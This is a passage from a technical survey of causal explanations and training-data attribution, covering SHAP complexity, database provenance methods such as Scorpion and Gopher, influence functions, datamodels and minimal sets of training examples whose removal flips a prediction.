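(1 − average label over the feature's possible values) / (1 + |Γ|).

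The analyst uses the smallest Γ that gives a positive score, and the best new values for it. Suppose one of ten equally likely ages reverses the decision, and eight of ten incomes reverse it after the address is changed. Age then scores 0.1 and income scores 0.8/2 = 0.4, so income ranks above age, the opposite of the original ranking.

Giving priority to the smallest Γ can, oddly, lower a feature's score when the feature gains another way to change the decision. If one income in a thousand would also reverse the decision without a change of address, the smallest Γ becomes empty and the income's score drops from 0.4 to 0.001. The scores also depend on the probabilities that the analyst assigns to the values.

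### When SHAP scores are tractable

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to features. To explain the label L of an input e, it uses the game

v(S) = average of L(e′) over the inputs e′ that agree with e on the features in S.

A feature outside S is not deleted but averaged over its possible values.

One of Bertossi's examples is the classifier (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which is equivalent to x₂ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃). This is the formula for the journey to Cherbourg, where x₁ is the train, x₂ is the flight and x₃ is the ferry. Suppose the flight is missing but the train and the ferry are present, so the journey is possible. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the train and the ferry each have a SHAP score of 7/24, and the absence of the flight has a score of −5/24. The database version of the Shapley value would give the train and the ferry 1/2 each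 and leave out the missing flight.

The three SHAP scores add up to 3/8, which is the label, 1, minus the average label over all inputs. The average is therefore 5/8, so five of the eight inputs get the label 1. The same calculation works for every classifier with yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs, so anyone who can compute the SHAP scores can also count the inputs labelled 1. SHAP is therefore intractable wherever counting is. This holds even for monotone formulas like the one above, which have no negation and at most two variables in each clause.

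SHAP takes polynomial time to compute for logical circuits with two properties, provided that the features are statistically independent. The first property is that at most one input to each "or" can be true at a time. The second is that the inputs to each "and" share no variables. The formula x₂ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) lacks the first property, because both sides of the "or" can be true at once. The equivalent formula x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₃) has both properties, so an algorithm can count the inputs that satisfy each side of the "or" and add the results. Four inputs satisfy the left side and one satisfies the right, for a total of five. Dropping either property makes counting #P-hard again.

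Decision trees convert efficiently into circuits of this kind, so their SHAP scores are tractable. Neural networks with binary activations can also be converted, but this can take exponential time.

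## Tests on planted errors in data and training sets

The theorems concern how hard it is to find and score causes, not whether the record with the highest score is the one that needs correcting. Researchers can answer that second question only with data whose faults they know. They usually start with fairly clean data, corrupt some records, run the explanation system, and compare the records it returns with the ones they corrupted.

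Suppose researchers corrupt 40 of 1,000 records and the system returns 50, of which 30 are corrupt. Its precision, the share of returned records that are corrupt, is 60 per cent. Its recall, the share of corrupt records it returns, is 75 per cent. The F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67 per cent. Researchers have tested only some explanation systems this way. They tried others on real data, where nobody knew the right answer in advance.

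### Correct outputs as evidence

An error usually makes some outputs wrong and leaves others correct, and the correct ones help to locate it. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2011), in *Tracing Data Errors with View-Conditioned Causality*, therefore define a cause using both the correct and the wrong outputs. Their example is a phone that infers what its owner is doing. It reports "driving" if at least two of three things are true: the phone's motion has no walking rhythm, the nearby cell towers change quickly, and there is a GPS signal. It reports "indoors" if there is no GPS signal and the light is dim.

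In one example, a phone is lying on a desk in a dim room, and its GPS receiver wrongly reports a signal. As a result, the phone incorrectly reports that its owner is driving and that its owner is not indoors. A view-conditioned cause is an input in a minimal set of inputs whose values could be changed to make every output correct, including those that were already correct. The other inputs in the set form its contingency set. Changing the GPS reading alone corrects both reports, so that reading has responsibility 1.

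Now suppose the phone is on a garden table at dusk, and only "driving" is wrong. Changing the GPS reading would correct that report but spoil the other one. Changing the accelerometer reading corrects "driving" and affects nothing else, so the accelerometer now has responsibility 1. The GPS reading drops to 1/2, because it could be at fault only if the light reading were wrong too. (Meliou and colleagues conclude that the GPS reading must be correct in such a case, which is more than their definition supports here.)

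These formulas contain "not", and inputs can change in either direction, so the fast algorithms for conjunctive queries do not apply. Meliou and colleagues instead translate the problem for a Max-SAT solver, a program that satisfies as many conditions in a list as it can. The hard conditions, which must be satisfied, are that every output is correct. The soft conditions are that the inputs keep their values. The more soft conditions the solver has to break, the lower the responsibility. Solvers took a few seconds on the larger problems.

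The method's average precision was close to 1 on tracking data from real mobile devices. In some settings it did 60 per cent better than the simple counterfactual test and 75 per cent better than Boolean influence, which measures how often changing an input would change an output. But the problems were small, as a typical phone had 10 to 12 sensors, and the version in Roy's slides has eight sensor features and five classifiers. The method also needs each classifier's formula, which is the lineage that a language model lacks.

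### Predicates for a surprising average

Many surprising results are totals or averages over thousands of records, and the lineage includes all of them. *Scorpion* (Wu and Madden, 2013) explains such a result with a predicate, a condition on the table's columns that selects a group of records. Its running example uses temperature readings from three sensors.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average |
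|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 34 | 35 | 35 | 34.7 |
| 12 noon | 35 | 35 | 100 | 56.7 |
| 1 pm | 35 | 35 | 80 | 50.0 |

The user marks the averages for noon and 1 pm as too high and the one for 11 am as normal. A predicate's influence on an average is the amount by which deleting the matching records lowers it, divided by the number of records deleted. Scorpion looks for the predicate with the highest value of

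λ × (mean influence on the marked results) − (1 − λ) × (largest influence on a normal result, ignoring sign),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The predicate "sensor 3" lowers the noon average by 21.7 and the 1 pm average by 15, but it also shifts the 11 am average by 0.17. The table also records battery voltage, which for sensor 3 fell from 2.63 at 11 am to 2.3 afterwards. "Voltage below 2.4" therefore has the same effect on the two marked averages and none on the normal one. With λ = 1/2 it scores 9.17 against 9.08, a narrow win for the more useful explanation, which is that the battery was running out.

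Trying every predicate takes time exponential in the number of columns, so Wu and Madden developed two faster searches. One splits the records into regions of similar influence, as a decision tree would, and merges neighbouring regions. The other, for counts and sums of non-negative values, starts with single conditions, combines them, and discards those with too little effect.

The second search depends on a kind of monotonicity, because deleting only some of a set of non-negative values never lowers a sum by more than deleting all of them. Influence per record does not have this property. Three records that contribute 1, 50 and 100 to a sum have a mean influence of 50.3, while the last two alone have a mean of 75. The search therefore also checks the most influential single record that matches a predicate before discarding that predicate.

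For the planted test, Wu and Madden generated ten groups of 2,000 records with values around 10. In five of the groups, they raised the values of a quarter of the records, those inside a box defined by ranges of two to four other columns. A quarter of those records were in a smaller box inside the first, and their values were raised further, to around 80 in the easy version and 30 in the hard one. The baseline was an exhaustive search limited to 40 minutes. Both fast searches reached similar F-scores and ran up to 150 times faster.

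The test also showed that planting errors does not determine a single correct answer. Scorpion scores each predicate by dividing the change in the result by the number of deleted records raised to a power c, which the user chooses. At c = 0 the number of records does not matter, and the best predicate covers the whole outer box and many normal records. As c rises, the predicate shrinks towards the inner box. Wu and Madden consider all these answers correct and conclude that no single ground truth exists. They report accuracy separately for each box, and a predicate that does well on one can do badly on the other.

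Scorpion also found faults that nobody had planted. In 2.3 million readings from 61 sensors in a real deployment, it correctly identified a dying sensor in one query and a sensor with a failing battery in another. But a single broken device is nearly as easy to describe as a planted error. Campaign spending was harder to explain. Wu and Madden asked why the Obama campaign had spent more than 10 million dollars on certain days in 2012, and treated payments above 1.5 million dollars as the correct answer. Scorpion returned a predicate that selected the media purchases from one company in one expense report. The predicate missed many of the other large payments, so its F-score was only 0.6.

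### Deletions that force other deletions

Scorpion treats the data as one table. In a database with several tables, deleting one record can make others meaningless, so a predicate alone does not determine what to delete. Roy and Suciu (2014), in *A Formal Approach to Finding Explanations for Database Queries*, define the intervention for a predicate as the smallest set of records whose deletion meets three conditions:

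- No remaining combination of joined records satisfies the predicate.
- If a record goes, so does every record that refers to it through a foreign key, a column that identifies a record in another table. For some keys, the user can require the reverse as well.
- Every remaining record still joins with records in the other tables.

The example has one table of authors, one of papers, and one that records who wrote what. JG and RR wrote paper P1 in 2001, and JG and CM wrote P2 in 2011. For the predicate "author JG, year 2001", the record that JG wrote P1 must be deleted. The user has set the key between authorship records and papers to work in both directions, because a paper could not exist without one of its authors, so P1 must be deleted too. The record that RR wrote P1 then refers to a missing paper and must also be deleted. JG stays in the author table because JG also wrote P2. If the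 keys worked only in the usual direction, the intervention would be the single record that JG wrote P1.

Roy and Suciu prove that each predicate has exactly one intervention and that applying the rules until nothing changes computes it in polynomial time. Adding data can make the intervention smaller. For example, without P2, JG's own record would join with nothing and would also be deleted.

The numerical example comes from the records of all 4 million births in the United States in 2010. Among babies of Asian mothers, 242,593 had a good score on the Apgar test of newborn health and 3,058 had a poor one, a ratio of 79.3. To explain why the ratio is so high, the system ranks predicates by how far the ratio falls after each predicate's intervention. Deleting the records of married mothers lowers it to 62.3. The next best predicate, prenatal care from the first trimester, lowers it only to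 75.1. The system scored all candidate predicates over four attributes in less than four seconds, using a standard database operation that counts records for every combination of values.

The ratio falls because the unmarried mothers who remain have a lower ratio, for whatever reason, so the result does not mean that marriage makes babies healthier. Roy and Suciu say they do not claim to establish causes. They also planted no errors, so their experiments show that the method is fast and gives plausible explanations but cannot show how often it is right.

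### Groups of training records that bias a model

Researchers apply the same idea to machine learning by replacing the query with a training run. Rain, a system from 2020, starts with a complaint about a query over a model's predictions. For example, a company might count the customers its model predicts will leave and complain that the number is too high. Rain then ranks the training records by how much each contributed to the problem. According to *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), Rain does this ranking with influence functions, which use derivatives of the loss to estimate how the model would change without a given record.

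Pradhan and colleagues' own system, Gopher, looks for groups of training records that make a classifier unfair. One of its measures of bias is the difference between two groups of people, such as men and women, in how often the classifier gives them the favourable prediction. If F is the bias of the original model and F′ the bias after retraining without a group of records, the group's causal responsibility is

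(F − F′) / F.

A group whose removal lowers the bias from 0.20 to 0.09 has a causal responsibility of 0.55. Despite its name, this score has little in common with responsibility in the database sense. It doesn't use a contingency set, and it is negative for a group whose removal increases the bias.

Gopher's search works in four steps:

1. List every single condition, such as "age 45 or over", that covers at least a chosen share of the training data, usually 5 per cent.
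2. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in one condition. Keep the merged pattern only if it still covers enough data and has a higher causal responsibility than both of the patterns that formed it.
3. Rank the patterns by causal responsibility divided by the share of data they cover.
4. Go down the ranking and skip any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen.

A merged pattern covers no more records than either pattern that formed it. If removing more records always removed more bias, no merged pattern could pass step 2. The search therefore depends on training data being non-monotone, containing both records that add to the bias and records that reduce it.

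During the search, Gopher estimates causal responsibility with second-order influence functions, which partly account for how records in a group interact. For small groups, this is up to 10,000 times faster than retraining. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without the records matching each top pattern to measure the real effect. Their baseline was a decision tree fitted to the estimated influence of single records. The three datasets covered 1,000 bank customers, 48,000 people in a census income survey, and 72,548 police stops in New York. The models were logistic regressions, support vector machines and a neural network with one layer of ten nodes.

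| Data and model | Gopher's top pattern | Data removed | Fall in bias | Baseline: data removed | Baseline: fall in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, logistic regression | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 32.3% |
| Income, neural network | Men with a bachelor's degree in private-sector jobs | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Police stops, logistic regression | Black people under 25, stopped outdoors, who fitted no relevant description | 16.9% | 25.6% | 13.2% | 27% |

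Gopher clearly does better than the baseline on credit risk, where the baseline also gave quite different trees depending on the software library used to fit the model. The other results are closer. On police stops, the baseline's top pattern removes more bias with less data than Gopher's, but its other two patterns are worse. On income, the baseline's third pattern removes 11 per cent of the bias with 5.9 per cent of the data, a better ratio than any of Gopher's top three, although Pradhan and colleagues write that the baseline's patterns cover more data and remove less bias.

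The income data contain a natural error that other researchers had already identified. Married people reported the income of their whole household, and the dataset has more married men than married women, so men appear to earn more. Removing everyone who is married, about 47 per cent of the data, removes almost all the bias. But Gopher's top patterns don't include "married", the simplest description of the error. Pradhan and colleagues say this is because the pattern scores low for the amount of data it covers, but by their formula it should score about 2, and the top pattern in the table scores 1.5. A likelier reason is that Gopher ranks patterns by estimated effects, and its estimates for this neural network, which has ten nodes, were far too low.

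Pradhan and colleagues also ran one test with planted errors. They added poisoned records designed to harm the model while resembling normal data, and a standard outlier detector found none of them. They sorted the training data into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two contained almost 70 per cent of the poisoned records. This recall figure does not show how many clean records those clusters also contained. The test also used clusters instead of predicates, so it supports the influence estimates more than the pattern search.

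As well as suggesting which records to delete, Gopher can search for one change to apply to every record in a group. In the credit data, changing the records of women aged 45 or over to describe men under 45 lowered the bias by 42 per cent, while deleting them lowered it by 55.2 per cent. Such a change shows which columns matter, but it replaces real people's records with invented ones.

### Shapley scores through a preprocessing pipeline

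Training data usually go through several processing steps. A program may join tables, convert words to numbers and make altered copies of images. The record to correct is in the original tables, and it can affect many training examples. In the slides *Towards Understanding End-to-end Learning in the Context of Data*, Zhang explains how the system Datascope assigns Shapley values to the original records.

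Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for classifiers in general, so Datascope replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. To label a new example, this classifier finds the K most similar training examples and goes by their labels. The value of a training set, for one test example, is the share of these K neighbours that have the correct label. If the N training examples are sorted from most to least similar, and mᵢ is 1 when example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are

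v(N) = m(N) / N

v(i) = v(i + 1) + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / max(K, i).

(The first line assumes that N is at least K.) The algorithm computes every score with one sort and one pass through the list. Suppose K is 1, the test image shows a cat, and the four training images, nearest first, are labelled cat, dog, cat and cat. The second image is actually a cat, mislabelled as a dog. Starting from the farthest image, the scores are 1/4 for the fourth, 1/4 for the third, −1/4 for the second and 3/4 for the nearest. They add up to 1 because the full set gives the correct answer. With many test examples, the algorithm averages each training image's scores across them.

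This game is not monotone, since adding a mislabelled neighbour can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. It is still easy to solve because only the nearest examples matter, and the algorithm can count the subsets in which a given example is among the nearest without listing them.

Unlike training, preprocessing steps provide a recorded derivation. If each step turns one record into one example, the provenance is trivial. If a step makes several copies of a record, deleting the record deletes all the copies. A join produces examples that need several records at once, as in a conjunctive query, but computing the scores still takes polynomial time for one-to-many joins. Steps such as rescaling a column by its average are harder to handle because they make every example depend on every record. Datascope therefore calculates the average once on the full data and keeps it fixed. With this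 shortcut, most of about 500,000 real pipelines fit the simple cases without joins.

The researchers gave some training examples wrong labels or added backdoors, hidden patterns that trigger a chosen wrong prediction. They then inspected the lowest-scoring examples first, and compared this order with a random one and with one based on Shapley values estimated by sampling. Zhang reports that the nearest-neighbour method takes less than a second on datasets of reasonable size, orders of magnitude faster than sampling.

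The scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier but not for the model that someone plans to use. Zhang says that this substitute works well in many cases and fails in others. It is particularly good at finding random wrong labels, because a mislabelled example usually has correctly labelled neighbours that reveal the error.

Tests of this kind also count every planted error equally, although some don't change the model's predictions. Zhang gives a way to identify these. If a person's age is missing and could be 1, 2 or 30, one can train a model on each completed table. If all three models make the same prediction, there is no need to find the true age. With nearest neighbours, an algorithm can check this without going through the completed tables, whose number grows exponentially with the number of missing values.

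### What a group shows that single examples do not

Ranking single examples works badly when several together cause an error. If the four training images are instead labelled dog, dog, dog and cat, and the three "dogs" are mislabelled cats, the classifier gets the test image wrong, yet each mislabelled image scores only −1/12. The single mislabelled image in the earlier set scored −1/4, which is three times as bad, even though it did not harm the prediction.

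Any one of the three images is enough to produce the wrong answer, so deleting just one does not change the prediction, and each has responsibility 1/3. With a predicate that describes all three, such as "images from the second camera", one test can delete them together and correct the prediction. The predicate also gives a clue to what went wrong and where to look for similar errors in new data, which a list of three image numbers does not.

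Predicates also make the search much smaller. A dataset of 1,000 records has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. On the credit data, Gopher searched about 63,000 candidate patterns of up to six conditions in 25 minutes. Most of the subsets it skipped have no short description, so a user could learn little from them.

If deleting a group stops an outcome, the group contains at least one actual cause, but its other members may be irrelevant. Deleting women aged 45 or over from the credit data removes half the bias, but this does not show that any particular woman's record is wrong. Gopher and Scorpion divide a group's effect by its size, which discourages large groups but does not identify which members matter.

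All these predicates rely on informative columns, and a document in a language model's training set has no column for age or battery voltage. A developer could search over recorded fields such as website, date and language, or use a classifier to label each document by topic. That might catch a faulty batch of web pages from one site, but it would not isolate a false claim that a thousand unrelated sites had each worded differently. The only label those pages shared might be a topic that also covered many accurate pages.

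The pattern search could run on such labels, because it needs only a list of groups and a score for each. Reliable scores would be harder to get. Gopher's estimates were already poor for a network with ten nodes, and checking them meant retraining the model without the group.

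## Experiments that remove training data and retrain

Retraining a model without some of its examples is the direct counterpart of deleting records from a database, and it shows the actual outcome of removing those examples. But with 10,000 examples, removing each one alone takes 10,000 training runs, and removing every pair takes about 50 million. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects of removal first and retrain only to check the estimates.

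### Influence functions

An influence function uses the effect of a very small change in a training example's weight to estimate the effect of removing that example. Let each training example i have a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. Normal training sets every weight to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. Let f be the output to explain, such as the probability that the trained model assigns to a label.

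1. Train the model with every weight at 1 and record f.
2. For each example, compute the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ, the rate at which f changes as the weight moves slightly away from 1.
3. Assume that f keeps changing at this rate until the weight reaches 0. Removing the example then changes f by −∂f/∂wᵢ, and removing a set changes it by the sum over the set.

Step 2 has an exact formula if the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training reaches that point. With n examples, the estimated change from removing example i is

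(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in parameter space that raises the example's loss fastest. Removing the example shifts the parameters that way because training no longer minimizes its loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The last factor, ∇f, converts the shift into a change in the output.

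A language model's loss has many low points, and its Hessian matrix H would have billions of rows, so researchers approximate the influence calculation. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises work by Juhan Bae and colleagues, who found that influence calculations on neural networks can differ from the effect of retraining without an example. The results are closer to the effect of adjusting the trained model to do without that example while keeping it near its current state.

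*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation by differentiating through the training run itself. The method starts from the final output and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it computes how a small change in the model's state would have affected the output, and how much each example in that batch contributed. This gives the exact derivative for that run. Step 3 is still an assumption, and it becomes less accurate as more data are removed.

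### Datamodels

A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, record the output each time, and fit the formula to the results. A linear datamodel has the form

θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ,

where zⱼ is 1 if example j was in the subset and 0 if not.

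If every subset is equally likely, the fitted θⱼ is the average output with example j minus the average output without it, which is the Banzhaf value. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. The outputs for the four possible subsets are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best linear fit is 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2. This fit predicts that removing one document from the full set lowers the output by 1/2, but the output stays at 1.

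Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit formulas that can represent such redundancy. Suppose a question requires two facts, and three interchangeable groups of documents teach each fact. The model answers correctly when

(a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ a₃) ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃).

This has the same form as the lineage of a query answer. It has nine minimal supports, its resilience is 3, and each group has responsibility 1/3. Its polynomial form contains products of up to six variables, so a datamodel restricted to pairs cannot express it. Heidari and colleagues use a compact sum of products that can include any number of variables.

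They tested it on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some redundant and some useful only together, and trained a small transformer from scratch on each subset they sampled. After training on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the normalised prediction error was 0.669 for the linear datamodel and 0.071 for the best new one. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variation in those results, and a single new datamodel explained 67 per cent. A fitted datamodel can partly replace the missing lineage, but the reasoning task had only 24 groups and still required 1,024 training runs.

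### The smallest set whose removal flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, tried to find what database researchers would call the resilience of a prediction. Their classifiers answer yes or no, depending on whether a predicted probability is above a threshold. The basic algorithm is greedy:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the probability.
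2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal pushes it furthest towards the threshold come first.
3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until the total carries the probability across the threshold. Return the examples counted so far.
4. If the list runs out first, report failure.

An iterative version adjusts the parameters to approximate removing the returned set, estimates the influences again, and then looks for a smaller set inside the returned one. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager had already proposed an algorithm similar to the basic one, to test whether economic findings depend on a few observations.

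The five tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying the sentiment of tweets, picking out the top-graded student essays, telling joy from sadness, and detecting hate speech. The training sets had between 6,920 and 18,000 examples. All the models were logistic regressions, which have a convex loss. Their inputs were either word counts or embeddings, which the language model BERT produces as numerical summaries of a text. Yang and colleagues then removed each returned set from the training data and retrained the model. The percentages below are shares of all test examples.

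| Task and input | Set found | Flip confirmed, basic | Flip confirmed, iterative | Mean size, basic | Mean size, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essays, words | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Essays, BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Joy or sadness, words | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
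| Joy or sadness, BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, words | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, words | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

Yang and colleagues prefer the iterative version because its sets are smaller, but retraining never confirmed more of its sets than of the non-iterative version's, and usually confirmed fewer. For tweets with BERT embeddings, about a quarter of the iterative version's sets failed to flip the prediction. The mean sizes include these failures, so some of the reduction in size may come from sets too small to flip the prediction. A confirmed set proves only that the resilience is no larger than the set's size.

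The algorithm can fail to find a set even when one exists. It found one for only about a tenth of the essays. In the training data, 10 per cent of essays had the top grade, and a classifier trained only on those would presumably give every essay that grade, so a set large enough to flip a low grade should almost always exist. Where the algorithm found none, it was because the summed estimates never reached the threshold.

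Some of the sets are very small. One film review praised a musical for rising above its plot of sex, drugs and show tunes, and the model wrongly classified it as negative. Removing a single training example, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs, reversed the prediction. That example is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions, for instance by arguing that the decisive examples are irrelevant or mislabelled. They add that a prediction may have several flipping sets, which would complicate the argument.

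### Relabelling instead of removing

In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) relabel training examples instead of removing them. Relabelling an example removes its influence towards one answer and adds influence towards the other, so flipping a prediction takes fewer changes than it would with removal.

| Data | Mean set size, iterative removal | Mean set size, relabelling |
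|---|---|---|
| Loans | 440 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 637 | 139 |
| Hate speech | 412 | 49 |

According to the abstract, relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training examples can always flip a prediction. But retraining confirmed a flip for 39 to 87 per cent of test examples, depending on the task. For film reviews, the average set of relabelled examples was about 2 per cent of the training data.

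The smaller sets are not always better at exposing errors. In one test, the researchers gave 30 per cent of the training examples wrong labels and looked for sets that would correct the model's mistakes. On the loan data, 34 per cent of the examples in the relabelling sets were mislabelled, compared with 63 per cent in the iterative removal sets. A random sample would contain about 30 per cent. On the hate speech data, the shares were 87 per cent for relabelling and 83 per cent for iterative removal.

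The size of a relabelling set is also not a resilience, because relabelling removes no training examples. It is closer to the number of sensor readings that must change in the earlier phone example.

### Where greedy selection fails

Greedy selection can miss a small set of training points whose removal would flip the model's answer, even when the loss is convex. Suppose a model fits a line through the origin to twelve points and answers "yes" if the slope is positive. Ten points are at (1, −1) and two are at (10, 1.2). The least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx² = 14/210 ≈ 0.067, so the answer is "yes".

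By the influence formula, removing one of the two distant points lowers the slope by about 0.025, and removing both lowers it by 0.051, which is not enough. Removing any of the other ten points raises the slope. The basic algorithm therefore reports failure, but removing both distant points actually gives a slope of −1. The estimate is far off because the formula treats Σx² as fixed at 210, while removing the two points reduces it to 10.

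Statisticians call this masking, because each distant point hides the effect of the other. A search that retrains after every deletion would succeed here. Deleting one distant point leaves a slope of 0.018, and deleting the other makes it negative. The iterative algorithm of Yang and colleagues does not search this way, because it starts from the set the basic algorithm returns and only makes it smaller.

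Retraining after every deletion doesn't always reveal the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction either. Suppose a prediction's score is 2.2 and the prediction flips if the score falls below 1.25. Two duplicate examples contribute 1.0 as long as at least one of them remains, and four other examples contribute 0.3 each. Removing both duplicates lowers the score to 1.2 and flips the prediction. But removing either duplicate alone has no effect, so a greedy search removes the other four examples instead, twice as many as necessary.

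Tests on random subsets rarely expose such errors. Removing a random 1 per cent of the data has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing both members of a particular pair. By contrast, a search for a set whose removal flips a prediction tends to select similar examples, which are the most likely to be redundant.

### A linear prediction with four examples

If the effects of removal really do add up, the greedy algorithm finds the resilience exactly. Suppose a prediction depends on four training examples with influences

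a = 0.5, b = 0.3, c = 0.2, d = 0.1,

and it flips once the removed weight exceeds 0.9. Removing the largest first gives totals of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so the resilience is 3. No other three examples can remove more than the three largest.

Removing a, b and c together flips the prediction, and no other set of three examples does. Removing any one of them flips the prediction once the other two are gone, so each has responsibility 1/3, even though a has 2.5 times the influence of c.

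Example d has positive influence but is not an actual cause. Removing d would change the prediction only if the weight already removed were more than 0.8 and at most 0.9. Removing other examples can only give totals of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, none of which is in that range. The same result follows from the minimal supports. The prediction stays the same as long as at least 0.2 of the original 1.1 remains, so a, b and c are each sufficient alone, and d belongs to no minimal support.

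Small changes can make d an actual cause. If d had an influence of 0.15, it would be decisive after the removal of a and b, and its responsibility would rise from 0 to 1/3. d can also become a cause if the data contain an opposing example e, with an influence of −0.15. Removing a, b, c and e takes away 0.85, and removing d then flips the prediction, so d has responsibility 1/5. Adding e could not make d a cause if the outcome were monotone and e belonged to no minimal support.

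Deciding whether an example like d is an actual cause is NP-complete in general. The same problem arises in weighted voting games, where each voter has a certain number of votes and a motion passes if it gets enough of them. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy, meaning that their choice never affects the result, is hard for the same reason.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly T. Each number becomes the influence of one training example, an extra example has influence 1, and the prediction flips when the total influence removed exceeds T. Removing the extra example flips the prediction only if the influence already removed is exactly T. The extra example is therefore an actual cause if and only if the subset-sum problem has a solution.

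For conjunctive queries, causes are always easy to find, but resilience is hard to compute for some queries. For a linear prediction, resilience is easy to compute, but causes can be hard to find because the minimal supports, unlike those of a query, can contain thousands of examples and be too numerous to list. The strongest causes are still easy to find, because every example in a smallest flipping set has the highest responsibility.

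The hardness also depends on influences having many digits. If an analyst rounds them to multiples of 0.0001, a program can go through the examples one by one and record the fewest needed to produce each possible total. For 18,000 examples and 10,000 totals, this takes about 180 million steps per candidate, which a computer can do in seconds. But influence estimates are seldom accurate to four decimal places, and an error of 0.05 changed the answer for d.

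### Facts stated in many documents

Suppose 40 interchangeable documents in the training data state a fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document has no effect. Each document is an actual cause, but its contingency set contains the other 39, so its responsibility is 1/40. Its Shapley value is also 1/40, but its Banzhaf value is about two in a trillion. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the data would therefore give each document a coefficient near zero.

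A model may need several documents to learn a fact, and more copies can make it more confident. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact and measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that were among the N highest-scoring ones. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a standard approximate influence method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in more detail.

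Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. If the model assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it have almost no gradient, and the gradients of the other tokens in the document outweigh theirs. They removed the factor by using the logarithm of the odds, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

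Low recall is not always an error, though. If removing one of 50 documents changes nothing, a score near zero correctly estimates the effect of that removal. Recall measures whether a method finds all the actual causes, most of which are not counterfactual causes. The change to the loss makes the scores less like estimates of single removals and more useful for finding documents to remove together. A retraining test on a separate set of real facts supports this. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents ranked highest by TRAK, accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the new loss, compared with 8 per cent without it. For EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 46 per cent with both changes, compared with 30 per cent without them.

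### How accurate attribution is for language models

The usual test of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and compute the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicts and the actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, by fine-tuning it 400 times on subsets of Wikipedia text.

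| Method | How it estimates the effect of a removal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar score for MAGIC, 0.97, on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on instructions, training only a small set of added parameters, and removed a random 1 per cent of the data. EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance on this test. MAGIC's score falls as the share of removed data rises towards 20 per cent. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training run.

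Noise in the retrained models lowers these scores too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare the variance due to training randomness with the variance due to the choice of subset. If the ratio is λ and researchers average R runs per subset, even a perfect method scores only about

1/√(1 + λ/R).

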